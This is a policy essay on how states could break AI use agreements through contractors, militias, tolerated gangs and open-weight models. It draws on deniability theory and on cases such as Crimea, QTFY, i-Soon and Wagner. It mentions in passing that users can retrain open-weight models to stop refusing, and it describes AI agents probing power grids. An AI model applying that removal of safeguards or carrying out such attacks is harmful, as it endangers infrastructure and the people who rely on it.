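# How states could break AI agreements through proxies and open-weight models, and what rules would hold them responsible

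## Agreements on how states use AI, and how a state could break one indirectly

Governments can try to limit the dangers of AI by agreeing to restrict either the technology or what states do with it. An agreement on the technology might cap the computing power used to train a model, or bar developers from releasing models above a certain level of ability. In an agreement on conduct, each state makes a use commitment, which is a promise not to use AI for certain acts, such as attacks on another country's hospitals or power stations. The promise applies whichever model the state uses.

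A state can break a commitment on how it uses AI without its own officials carrying out the prohibited act. It can hire a company, arm a militia, or choose not to stop a criminal gang. If these proxies use a model that anyone can download, no AI company has a log of their requests. The injured state then has to establish who carried out the act and why the state that made the commitment should be responsible for people who do not formally work for it. Governments have argued over both problems for decades in cases of proxy warfare and state-backed hacking.

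### Downloadable models and the case for limiting use

A language model is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and determine what the model produces from a given input. If the developer publishes that file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can copy it and run it on machines they own or rent. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can read and log those requests and close an account that looks dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use the copies they download, and a user with some skill can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Companies also sell hosted access to open-weight models, so use of a downloadable model may still be logged. A state that wanted to avoid leaving logs at an AI company would download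 the file and run the model itself.

Limits on training and release depend on pressuring a fairly small number of developers. They come too late for a model that is already public, because copies are on machines in many countries and no authority can recall them. A commitment on use still applies to those copies because it covers what a state does with a model.

Kyle Chan writes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that a few hundred dollars buys the use of models that outperform all but the world's best human programmers. His essay opens a collection by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019. Another contributor, Zheng Lefeng, compares AI with nuclear weapons. The nuclear regime kept bombs away from terrorists through strict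 control of materials, duties on governments to police their own institutions and companies, and a shared conviction among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng doubts that much of this would work for AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to copy, and recommends that governments avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and concentrate on preventing the most catastrophic uses. Zheng has terrorists and criminals in mind, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to states, which are better able than gangs to obtain a model that another government tries to withhold.

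Use commitments are also politically attractive because they require a government to give up very little. A state that agrees not to attack power grids with AI can still build whatever models it likes. That matters in Washington, where US President Donald Trump has resisted anything broader, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). It may matter in Beijing too, judging by Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, who wants measures that target clearly defined high-risk applications and leave room for lawful uses and economic development.

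The drawback of these agreements is that use is hard to observe. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the same collection, points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes other weapons easier to control, and that states have never agreed on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. A very large training run occupies a data centre full of specialised chips, which an inspector could visit. Running a finished model takes a small fraction of that hardware, and the same machine might be used both to draft invoices and to attack an electrical substation. Most of the evidence about whether a commitment on use is being kept will therefore appear after someone has broken it, and will concern a particular incident.

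### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China have discussed AI repeatedly during 2026. They have set up forums for talks, but they have published no commitment on how they use AI that deals with proof or with responsibility for other people's acts. Their closest earlier attempts are a 2015 pledge on commercial hacking and a November 2024 understanding, reached in Lima, that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls the Lima understanding "largely symbolic".

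The 2026 US-China talks on AI began with a concern about criminals and terrorists. On 14 May, during a summit in Beijing between Trump and China's President Xi Jinping, a Reuters article carried by TechCentral reported that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. The AI company Anthropic had recently shown with its Mythos model how quickly AI could find serious flaws in widely used software, and officials feared that criminal or terrorist groups would use it against markets and banks. The leaders also agreed at the summit to open talks on AI between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

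By early September, the reported American priority was AI-directed cyberattacks. *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* (Stan, 2026) summarizes press accounts based on anonymous sources. In those accounts, the United States proposed that AI laboratories on both sides "police themselves" and share information to help stop such attacks from spreading. As reported, the proposal was a request to companies, and neither government would have promised to refrain from such attacks itself.

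China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Xi was on a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The seventh item in the official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), establishes an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet closely matches this item but uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has AI. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) quotes the American wording and notes that neither the dialogue nor the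 channel has any means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures. These fall short of arms control, but are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and may lower the risk of accidental escalation.

The channel was still a plan in November. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who speaks for the American side on AI, said before the next summit that the dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct alert line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety but did not specify them. The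 official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. It quotes Xi only as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

Bessent made the most specific claim a day later, in a television interview that Reuters reported and AsiaOne republished as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Elsewhere in the interview he described a narrower promise, that no *major* military operation should begin without a human being involved. A single drone strike would fall under the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one. Xinhua does not mention military decisions, so for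 now the only evidence of this commitment is one participant's description. Neither account mentions contractors or armed groups. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Non-state actors and proxies

The May protocol is aimed at "non-state bad actors", and much of the thinking around the talks has the same focus. Chan suggests three forms of cooperation: common safety guidelines, so that attackers cannot seek out a less restrictive model in either country; exchange of information about people who have tried to misuse models; and emergency lines for use in a crisis. The protocol and Chan's proposals both treat the two governments as partners against an outside threat. In Chan's example of a crisis, a non-state group attacks one country and makes the attack look as though it came from another. A phone call between the two governments could clear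 that up if neither was involved in the attack.

The arrangement works less well if the group has a patron in one of those governments. Information that the victim shares may then reach the people who ordered the attack. An agreement that covers only non-state actors also gives the patron an excuse, because it can blame the attack on a group outside the government.

Qi questions the division between state and non-state domains, arguing that they are "not insulated from one another". Qi points out that models, data, skilled people, cloud services and open-source tools all move across borders and between institutions, and that private companies and even individual developers often work where state regulation meets non-state use. Qi concludes that promises between governments are not enough, and proposes also involving industry, researchers and international organisations, on the model of epidemic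 early-warning networks. Qi is describing ordinary commerce and research, and does not accuse any government of hiding behind a company or a gang, but the overlap would make hiding easy. When a firm's engineers work for private clients one month and for a ministry the next, it is hard to tell from the label "non-state" whose purposes they are serving.

A proxy, the more useful notion, is a person or group outside the state's formal apparatus whose acts serve the state with its direction, support or toleration. Direction means that officials tell the group what to do. Support means money, weapons, training or shelter, with or without orders. Toleration means that officials know what the group is doing and could act against it, but do not. Some writers use the word only for groups that a state directs or supports. The broader definition is better suited to designing an agreement, because the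 drafters have to decide how to treat tolerated groups. It also covers respectable companies with government contracts as well as gangs, and it applies equally to the United States, its partners and their rivals. Calling a group a proxy does not settle whether the state is legally responsible for its acts.

### A power cut in four variants

Suppose two states, A and B, agree not to use AI agents to disrupt each other's electricity grids. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. It can search a network for weaknesses, write code to exploit them and try something else when that fails. Chan describes hundreds or thousands of agents doing this in parallel, for example to attack a major utility.

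B then suffers an outage. B's investigators trace it to agents running an open-weight model on rented servers in a third country. Four explanations would fit that finding.

| Variant | Who ran the agents | A's part | Does a promise that "A will not use AI agents" cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contractor | A company under contract to A's intelligence service | A hired the company | Probably, if the service ordered this attack; less clearly if it hired the company for other work |
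| 2. Militia | A militia that chose the target itself | A arms and pays the militia | The wording leaves it open |
| 3. Gang | A criminal gang | A's police know of the gang and leave it alone | Hardly, since A used nothing |
| 4. Disguise | A's own intelligence service, posing as criminals | A did everything | Yes |

The last column assumes the promise is worded in its plainest form. It suggests that B can fail to show a breach for two unrelated reasons. In the disguise variant, the wording is adequate but B lacks evidence because A has made itself look like someone else, so better forensics would help. In the gang variant, B could have complete evidence, including the names of the gang's members and of the police officers who ignored them, and still find that A had kept its promise as written. Only better drafting would help B there. The contractor and militia variants involve some of both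 problems.

People use "attribution" for three different things that B might now do. Technical attribution means using forensic and intelligence evidence to identify the machines, tools and people behind an act. Here it would begin with the rented servers and might end with the contractor's employees, without showing who their client was. The model's country of origin would not reveal its user either. In the interview that AsiaOne republished, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. If such a model is open-weight, its origin shows who built it, but the attacker could be anyone who downloaded it.

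Political attribution is a government's public statement that another state was behind an act. B's leaders may decide whether to make one for reasons unrelated to the strength of the case. They might keep quiet to protect an intelligence source or a trade negotiation, or accuse A early to deter a second attack. Legal attribution is the finding that an act counts as a state's own under international law. For the contractor and the militia, this depends on how closely A controlled them, and international courts have disagreed about how much control is required.

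B may well achieve one of these without the others. For example, it could know exactly which militiamen ran the agents but have no legal finding against A. It could also publicly denounce A based on an intercepted call that it will never show to a court.

B's investigators will have most trouble telling the gang's attack from one that A ran itself and disguised as a gang's. Both may leave the same traces on the servers, criminal tools and perhaps a demand for money, although A broke its promise outright in the disguised attack and ran no agents at all in the gang's. In both cases A will blame criminals and offer to help find them. A government that had never heard of the gang would truthfully give the same reply.

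## What deniability is and when it works

When A blames criminals for the power cut, some audiences will be more willing to accept the denial than others. B's intelligence service may have an intercepted call in which one of A's officials gives the order. Governments that trade with both countries have not heard the call and would rather not take sides, while A's own citizens may believe what their government tells them. Deniability therefore depends on the audience as well as on the act and the denial. A state has deniability if it can dispute its part in an act without the audience that matters, usually whoever could punish the state, rejecting the denial. A might therefore have deniability with its trading partners and none with B.

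Deniability is different from secrecy and anonymity. The attack would be secret if B mistook the outage for an equipment fault. It would be anonymous if B knew that someone had attacked the grid but could not tell who. In either case A has nothing to deny yet. Deniability matters once people suspect A, and it can last even when they are nearly sure. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, point out that Iran denied involvement in the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities despite video evidence, and that Israel stayed silent for over a decade about its 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear facility. They count silence as an implicit denial.

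An audience may also disbelieve a denial without rejecting it. Rejecting it means acting on the disbelief, for example by accusing the state in public, imposing sanctions or striking back.

### From plausible denials to open secrets

The United States wrote deniability into policy on 18 June 1948, when the National Security Council issued directive NSC 10/2. The directive told the CIA to conduct covert operations against hostile foreign states and in support of friendly ones. As quoted in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, it defined these as operations planned so that U.S. responsibility would not be evident to unauthorized persons and so that, if an operation was uncovered, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". The directive permitted propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage and help for guerrillas, among other activities,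 but excluded armed conflict by recognized military forces.

The definition requires the state's role to stay hidden and the state to be able to disclaim it if it is discovered, but does not specify whom the disclaimer has to convince or for how long. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) find that later writers were no clearer. Some use "plausible deniability" to mean a state's denial to other states, which *Revisiting plausible deniability* (Poznansky, 2022) calls the state model. Others mean a president's denial of personal knowledge, which shifts the blame to subordinates. The second kind would do little to help a government accused of breaking a use commitment, because a leader who blames a rogue official concedes that the state's own personnel did it.

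British officials drew a more useful distinction in 1964, when Britain was running covert campaigns in Yemen and Indonesia. In an "untraceable" operation, nobody could prove the government's involvement, and ideally nobody would suspect it. In a "deniable" one, there might well be arguable evidence of official involvement, but ministers thought it politically feasible to deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. An operation could therefore be deniable even if nobody believed the denial.

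Cormac and Aldrich think that most well-known covert actions of the Cold War were deniable only in this weaker sense. American newspapers reported on the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan hinted openly that the United States was arming the Afghan resistance, and senators toured the border area. In such cases the sponsor's role was apparent but unacknowledged. A government can nearly always refuse to acknowledge its role, but whether that role becomes visible depends on journalists, defectors and the other side's spies.

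Governments went on doing this because an implausible denial was still useful. One use was to send a message. Egypt's President Nasser knew about the British operation against his interests in Yemen and sent its leaders a Christmas card. In 1980 Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, refused to deny that Britain was sending arms to Afghanistan, since a denial would have eased the pressure on Moscow to negotiate. Another use was to delay a response, because the operation continues while the victim's allies argue over what happened, and the damage is done before they are ready to act. Cormac and Aldrich add that openly acknowledging an operation would invite condemnation and retaliation, so even an implausible denial is worth maintaining.

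Their evidence consists only of operations that came to light. They accept that others may have stayed hidden, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often denials are believed. Some operations also failed to convey their intended message. In the 1960s, British special forces raided Indonesian territory to deter the Indonesian army, but the army's internal communications were so poor that the raids did not have the intended effect.

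The uses also differ in how well they would carry over to an AI agreement. A might like B to suspect that A can switch off B's power stations, but would like this less if B responded by abandoning its own promise not to use AI agents against A's grid. Delay would be valuable to A whether or not B responded this way.

### When the other side plays along

The political scientist Austin Carson goes further in *Secret Wars* (2018), arguing that a rival may help keep the secret. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew, but neither Washington nor Moscow said so publicly. An announcement would have brought demands at home for a response against the Soviet Union itself, which Washington did not want. Moscow's efforts to hide its role were a sign that it also wanted to keep the war limited. Carson uses the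 term "tacit collusion" for cases like this, in which a rival does not believe a denial but chooses not to reject it.

Cormac and Aldrich give a later example from Syria, where dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in February 2018. The lack of official acknowledgement helped to defuse a possible crisis between Washington and Moscow.

Collusion of this kind requires a victim that fears escalation more than it wants to punish the attacker. It also requires that nobody else expose the attacker, which has become harder to ensure. De Buchet (2025), in *Crisis of Secrecy*, argues that investigators outside government, using publicly available technology, have made most Russian denials implausible. A government cannot quietly overlook an attack that journalists have already traced. B would also find it much harder to ignore a blackout, which its citizens would want explained, than an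 AI-directed intrusion into a ministry's files.

### Crimea, 2014

In late February 2014, armed men in Russian-style uniforms without insignia took over the parliament building and other key sites in Crimea, then under Ukrainian control. Ukrainians called them "little green men". On 4 March Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said they were local self-defence units. A disputed referendum followed on 16 March, and Russia annexed the peninsula two days later. In April Putin acknowledged that Russian servicemen had been there.

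The denial did not persuade Western governments. Sukin and Hedgecock write that there was "hardly any question" where the men had come from. The United States and the European Union announced their first sanctions on 17 March, a month before Russia's admission.

Cormac and Aldrich's account fits the sequence fairly well. Russia kept up the denial during the operation and dropped it once the operation had succeeded. They also note that Western news outlets, used to giving both sides, respectfully reported Moscow's denials about its forces in Ukraine despite ample evidence against them. That could have slowed a response. But Ukraine's government had been in office for only a few days, its army was weak, and no NATO member was obliged to defend it, so Russia might have taken Crimea just as quickly if it had acted openly.

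Carson's argument fits less well, because Western leaders rejected Russia's denial. They publicly blamed Russia and punished it economically, but stayed out of the fighting. The episode is a poor example of collusion because it shows that governments can reject a denial and still avoid escalation. At most, the missing insignia signalled that Russia wanted to limit the confrontation, and the West may have been content to keep it limited.

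Survey experiments can vary one feature of a hypothetical attack, which is impossible with a real case such as Russia's use of unmarked troops in Crimea. Williamson (2023), in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability*, asked Americans about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. According to Sukin and Hedgecock's summary, respondents blamed a sponsoring state less when it used a proxy, but were no less supportive of forceful retaliation against proxies than against states.

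Sukin and Hedgecock ran their own experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy, varying whether an attack came through a proxy and whether it was a cyber operation. The cadets were more likely to choose an escalatory response to a deniable attack than to an undeniable one, but the responses they chose were less intense. The researchers' explanation is that deniable attacks are low on the escalation ladder, where moving up a step carries little risk. Part of the result may follow from the definition of escalation. If it means responding more severely than the original attack, a minor attack leaves more room to escalate than a major one. Cadets answering a questionnaire may also choose differently from a cabinet that has allies to consult. Still, the finding that deniability softens retaliation without preventing it resembles what happened over Crimea.

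### Canfil's model: when a proxy stops being worth it

If the victim decides whether to reject a denial, the attacker has to guess what the victim will accept as evidence. Rid and Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that it depends on judgement as well as forensics. Justin Canfil later built a formal model around the victim's decision in *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (*Journal of Cybersecurity*, 2022). The model predicts that proxies lose much of their value once victims accept circumstantial evidence, especially for a state that everyone already suspects.

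The following example simplifies Canfil's reasoning, using invented numbers and different notation. Suppose A has decided to attack B's grid and is choosing between its own intelligence service and a proxy.

1. If B holds A responsible, A suffers a cost C. Let C be 100.
2. B holds A responsible with probability *p* if A's own service does the work, and with a lower probability *q* if a proxy does it.
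3. The proxy therefore saves A an expected (*p* − *q*) × C. This is the value of the deniability it provides.
4. The proxy also brings extra costs, *k*. It wants payment, and it may bungle the job, disobey or talk. Let *k* be 20.
5. A uses the proxy only if (*p* − *q*) × C is greater than *k*.

The values of *p* and *q* depend on what evidence B accepts. If B insists on direct proof of an official's involvement, such as an intercepted order, a proxy helps A a great deal. If B is satisfied with motive, timing, choice of target and A's past behaviour, a proxy helps less, because these point to A regardless of who carried out the operation.

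| B's approach to evidence | A's reputation | *p* (own service) | *q* (proxy) | Value of deniability | Net gain from using the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insists on direct proof | Any | 60% | 10% | 50 | +30 |
| Accepts circumstantial evidence | Usual suspect | 90% | 80% | 10 | −10 |
| Accepts circumstantial evidence | No record of such attacks | 70% | 30% | 40 | +20 |

The usual suspect in the second row does better to use its own people, because it will probably be blamed anyway and its own service is more reliable. It can do this only if it has enough skilled staff. A proxy gives a state without them abilities it cannot get elsewhere, so *k* may be negative and the proxy attractive even if it provides no deniability. A state with no record of such attacks still gains from a proxy, and gains more if it can plant clues that point to the usual suspect.

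The prediction assumes that the attacker knows roughly how the victim will judge the evidence, and that deniability is a main reason for using proxies, although governments also hire them because they are cheap or quickly available. It further assumes that a victim that is confident enough will act on its belief, which the Americans declined to do in Korea. Canfil's prediction therefore applies to governments that want a reason to punish A and will accept circumstantial evidence, while Carson's theory applies to governments that want to avoid a confrontation and can always ask for more proof.

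The London research institute Chatham House (2026) describes how Google, Microsoft and the security company Recorded Future identify possible state proxies. They look for signs that a group is aligned with a government, such as its choice of targets, the timing of its attacks and its use of the same tools. Professionals routinely rely on such circumstantial evidence, but they avoid claiming that a state firmly commands a group unless the evidence is overwhelming. A proxy may therefore still protect its sponsor against the specific charge of having given the order. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an earlier article by Canfil, also warns against treating a sophisticated attack as a sign of state involvement, because investigators who do so overlook states that aid or outsource to non-state groups.

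Data on past cyber operations can only partly test the prediction. Public records identify state operations only when someone has detected them and linked them to a state. If a proxy hid the state's role completely, the operation is missing from the records or appears as ordinary crime. The records can therefore show whether proxies account for a growing or shrinking share of exposed operations, but not of all operations, because they miss the ones where deniability worked best. Even a clear shift towards in-house work would have more than one possible explanation, since a state may have trained more hackers of its own.

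### What an AI agreement would change

There is a plausible argument that a binding agreement on the use of AI would make deniability more valuable. It has four premises.

1. Without an agreement, a state that others catch using AI agents against a power grid faces embarrassment and whatever retaliation the victim chooses.
2. A binding agreement adds to that cost. The other parties may suspend their own promises, impose agreed penalties or refuse to sign anything else with the violator.
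3. The added cost falls on a state only if the others hold it responsible.
4. A proxy makes it less likely that they will.

Each percentage point by which a proxy reduces the chance of blame is therefore worth more to the violator than before. In the simplified model, if the agreement raises C from 100 to 300, the value of deniability to the usual suspect rises from 10 to 30. That is more than the 20 a proxy costs, so a state that would have used its own service now hires a proxy.

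The second premise is the weakest at present. Nothing the United States and China published in 2026 attaches a penalty to any use of AI, so exposure would still bring either of them mostly embarrassment and a setback in relations. The third premise depends on how an agreement is drafted, because it could also make a state answerable for groups it merely tolerates, in which case denying that it gave any orders would not clear it.

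The argument also does not imply more violations. Before the agreement, the usual suspect, A, had the lowest expected loss when it used its own service, at 90. Afterwards its lowest expected loss is 260, through the proxy (an 80 per cent chance of losing 300, plus 20 for the proxy). A would then gain only from an attack worth more than 260 to it. An agreement could therefore prevent most attacks and still push the remaining ones towards proxies, which would make them harder to attribute.

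The main objection is that the victims would change their behaviour as well. A government that has signed an agreement has a reason to pay for better monitoring, share evidence with other parties and be suspicious when a violation is conveniently blamed on criminals. Public denials would also be less convincing, because everyone would know that a violator had more to gain from lying. Suppose these changes halve the difference a proxy makes for the usual suspect, from ten percentage points to five. With C at 300, deniability is worth 15. That is more than the 10 it was worth without an agreement but less than the proxy costs, so A goes back to using its own service or gives up the idea. Deniability would be worth less than it was without an agreement only if the difference shrank by more than a factor of three, the factor by which C grew.

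It is hard to say which effect would be larger, but two considerations count against the objection. First, B may look harder and keep quiet about what it finds. Second, if B values the agreement, publicly accusing A could force B to choose between punishing A, which might end the agreement, and letting everyone see that violations go unpunished. B can avoid that choice by accepting a story that criminals were responsible. This would be collusion in Carson's sense, though B would be protecting the agreement, whereas the Americans in Korea were trying to avoid a larger war.

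The agreement may also change who has to be convinced. Without an agreement, B's leaders can act on circumstantial evidence whenever they like. If they promise not to impose a penalty until a panel has found a violation, and the panel requires direct proof, A's proxy becomes very useful again. With the figures from the first row of the table and C at 300, an attack through a proxy then has an expected cost of 50, compared with 90 for the usual suspect without an agreement.

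## Contractors, militias and criminal groups as state proxies

In Canfil's model, a proxy's unreliability is a drawback for its sponsor. Governments accepted that drawback early in the history of hacking. Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), a book on hackers who work for states, repeats Jason Healey's view that cyber conflict began in earnest in 1986, when German hackers searched thousands of US computer files and sold what they stole to the KGB.

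### What a state gains and what it gives up

Proxies give a state greater reach, additional skills and distance from their actions. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026), a Chatham House study of Russia's proxies in its war on Ukraine, describes contractors as a source of extra capacity and specialised skills for the intelligence services. Proxies also make attacks harder to attribute and help to shield both the state and individual hackers from sanctions, according to the study. Kevin O'Brien, whose work on private military companies is cited in *Projecting Power How States Use Proxies in Cyberspace* (2020), says states use proxies partly because the public at home watches them less closely than it watches regular forces.

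The proxy gets money, weapons or freedom from arrest. Its interests overlap only partly with the sponsor's, so the sponsor loses some control over targets and timing. The sponsor also loses secrecy, because outsiders know about the work, and they keep records, quarrel with their employers and travel to countries where police can arrest them. The work may also be poor. Many pro-Russian activist groups can do little more than overload a website for a few hours.

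States find it hard to hide their role without losing some control over the proxy. To supervise a proxy closely, officials have to give orders, check results and pay regularly, all of which leaves evidence. If they keep their distance, the proxy has more freedom to do as it likes.

### Maurer's three relationships and Chatham House's spectrum

Maurer sorts proxies by what the state does. In *delegation*, according to Lawfare's review of the book, the state hands certain tasks to the proxy and keeps control of it. In *orchestration*, it gives money and logistical help to a group that shares its ideology and goals. In *sanctioning*, it makes a group's activity possible by ignoring it. Sanctioning here means approval, not punishment, and corresponds to what earlier sections called toleration. In the power-cut example, A delegates to the contractor, orchestrates the militia and sanctions the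 gang. The disguised attack involves no proxy.

Hakmeh and her co-authors sort Russian proxies mainly by type of group, then estimate the state's control over each type. The last column below gives the approximate equivalent in Maurer's terms, a comparison the study does not make.

| Kind of proxy | State control, as Chatham House rates it | Examples | Closest relationship in Maurer's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
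| Groups that intelligence services commission | High to medium | Contractors or activists guided through one campaign | Delegation |
| Mercenaries and contractors | Medium | Firms selling custom malware and intrusions | Delegation |
| Tolerated criminals | Medium | Conti, LockBit | Sanctioning |
| Ideologically aligned activists | Low to medium | KillNet, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn | Orchestration, or none |
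| Commercial enablers | No direct relationship | Hosting firms that knowingly serve criminals | Sanctioning, or none |

A sixth kind, groups that run influence campaigns, cuts across the others.

The Chatham House scheme is better at showing how varied the groups are, and it allows for groups that move between categories or belong to several at once. Its weakness for drafting an agreement is that it counts groups that are merely *aligned* with a state as proxies. A group of sympathisers who had never met an official could qualify, and a state can hardly be held responsible for everyone who agrees with it.

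The other weakness is that the ratings depend on what investigators know. The study puts CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, or CARR, in the row for activists, whom it calls primarily self-directed. Elsewhere, Hakmeh and colleagues report that US prosecutors believe Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, founded and funded CARR. If the prosecutors are right, the group belongs near the top of the table. Outsiders will often make this kind of mistake, because a skilled sponsor makes the group it directs look independent.

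### QTFY, a contractor with many customers

Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a Chinese company founded in 2018, employed a group of hackers who called themselves QTFY and their tools QT. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized internet domains that two of those tools depended on.

An advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the CNMF, a military cyber unit, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), explains how the tools worked. QScan searched the internet for weak points, using a library of more than 200 ready-made attacks. It looked for openings in intended victims' networks and also infected household devices such as routers. On one day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks. QTRouter then passed the hackers' traffic through a chain of these devices and rented servers, so that an intrusion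 from China might seem to come from a house near the victim. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* quotes an FBI official who said there were infected devices in more than 130 countries.

According to the FBI, the main users were China's army and the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. The company had business relationships with at least two of the ministry's units. Former soldiers on its staff used their old contacts to win contracts and subcontracts. Its hackers bought and sold access to victims' networks on freelance markets. The Hacker News (2026) calls the group a "digital quartermaster" and it did equip other hackers, as well as doing its own hacking.

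Several kinds of evidence connected the company to the state:

- Payments from the ministry. CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* reports that investigators took these as a sign that the company was hacking on behalf of China.
- Addresses and accounts. Investigators traced an attempt on NASA in 2019 to internet and email addresses in China. A Gmail account with "qtfy" in its name received complaints from American victims in 2019 and 2020.
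- Traces of the users. Identifying text that their software sent from Chinese addresses indicated that government personnel in several parts of China had used QTRouter.

The payments are good evidence that the ministry was a customer, but weaker evidence that it ordered any particular intrusion, because the FBI says QTFY also had customers outside the Chinese government. B would have the same problem after the power cut if it traced the agents to a contractor that worked for both A's intelligence service and private clients. B would need evidence linking the service to that job, such as an invoice or the service's own connection to the tools.

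The public case took eight years. The Hacker News reports that Lumen, a telecommunications company whose researchers followed the network, had been tracking it for 18 months and working with the FBI for about a year. The FBI's own inquiry began much earlier. Cybersecurity Dive writes that the origins of the hacking had stayed hidden for years and that nobody could previously trace it directly to China. This seems to conflict with the Chinese addresses in the NASA case, but an address shows roughly where a hacker was working and is weak evidence of who employed them.

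China rejected the accusation the next day. In Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called the United States the world's biggest "hacking and surveillance empire". Lin accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center and said Washington had never responded to that and other cases.

The day after that, the Justice Department corrected its first announcement, which had listed NASA, the Senate, the Federal Reserve and other agencies as victims. The Next Web's *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* reports that the new version called them targets, only some of which the hackers had breached. The confirmed breaches included Department of Energy laboratories in September 2024. The attempt on NASA failed because the agency had already patched the software,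 according to a footnote in the FBI's affidavit described by The Free Press Journal. The error did not affect the evidence about who ran QTFY, but it gave anyone inclined to believe Lin a reason to doubt the rest of the department's account.

### i-Soon and the price of an inbox

In February 2024 someone who has never been publicly identified posted online internal files from another Chinese contractor, i-Soon, including contracts, product brochures and employees' chats. SecurityWeek's *US Indicts China's iSoon 'Hackers-for-Hire' Operatives* reports that a year later American prosecutors unsealed charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police.

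The files and the charges show a fairly ordinary business. According to the Justice Department's indictment, the company had over 100 employees at times and took in tens of millions of dollars in about 2021, and its executives expected revenue of about $75 million by 2025. Chinese security agencies paid it between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. Managers courted officials at banquets, employees complained about their pay, and the leaked chats include talk of rigging bids with competitors.

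i-Soon did some of its hacking on orders, but it also hacked people on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. When an agency buys stolen emails that it never asked for, nobody in government chose the victim, but the hackers stole the emails because a government agency was likely to buy them. A promise not to *direct* attacks would not cover such purchases.

TechRepublic's *DoJ Busts Alleged Global Hacking-for-Hire Network* reports that the two police officers allegedly hired i-Soon's hackers to hide their own involvement. Some buyers must also have wanted the hackers' skills, since dozens of regional bureaus were buying from the company and many presumably lacked hackers of their own. If AI can replace programmers as cheaply as Chan suggests, a provincial bureau has less need to buy those skills. It would still have reason to hire a contractor to hide its involvement, but a much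 smaller and less skilled firm could do that.

### Wagner, from denial to the defence ministry

Wagner was a private army that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin set up in 2014 with Dmitry Utkin, a former Russian military intelligence officer. Its men fought in eastern Ukraine, then in Syria, Libya, Sudan, the Central African Republic and Mali. Russian law bans mercenary activity and does not provide for private military companies, so officials could say that no such organisation existed. When a journalist asked President Putin in January 2020 about Russian fighters in Libya, he said that any Russians there did not represent the state or receive money from it. Prigozhin denied any connection with Wagner and sued journalists who reported one.

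The St Petersburg news site Fontanka was writing about Wagner in 2015, a year after it began. Wagner's main training base, at Molkino in southern Russia, adjoined a base of the GRU's special forces. Utkin attended a Kremlin reception in December 2016 and appeared in a photograph with Putin. In 2021 the BBC published material from a tablet that a Wagner fighter had left in Libya, along with a list of military equipment that experts thought could only have come from Russian army stocks.

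The denials had practical consequences for the fighters. In February 2018, before the battle in Syria in which dozens of Russians died, American officers used an emergency telephone line to ask the Russian command about the force advancing on them. Jim Mattis, then US defence secretary, later told senators that the Russians had said the force was not theirs. After that denial, the Americans destroyed it. The line worked as intended because both sides avoided a clash between their regular forces, but it did not reveal the truth about Wagner. The channel that the United States and China have planned for AI incidents could have the same limitation. However, a state that disowns a proxy over such a line gives up its ability to protect it.

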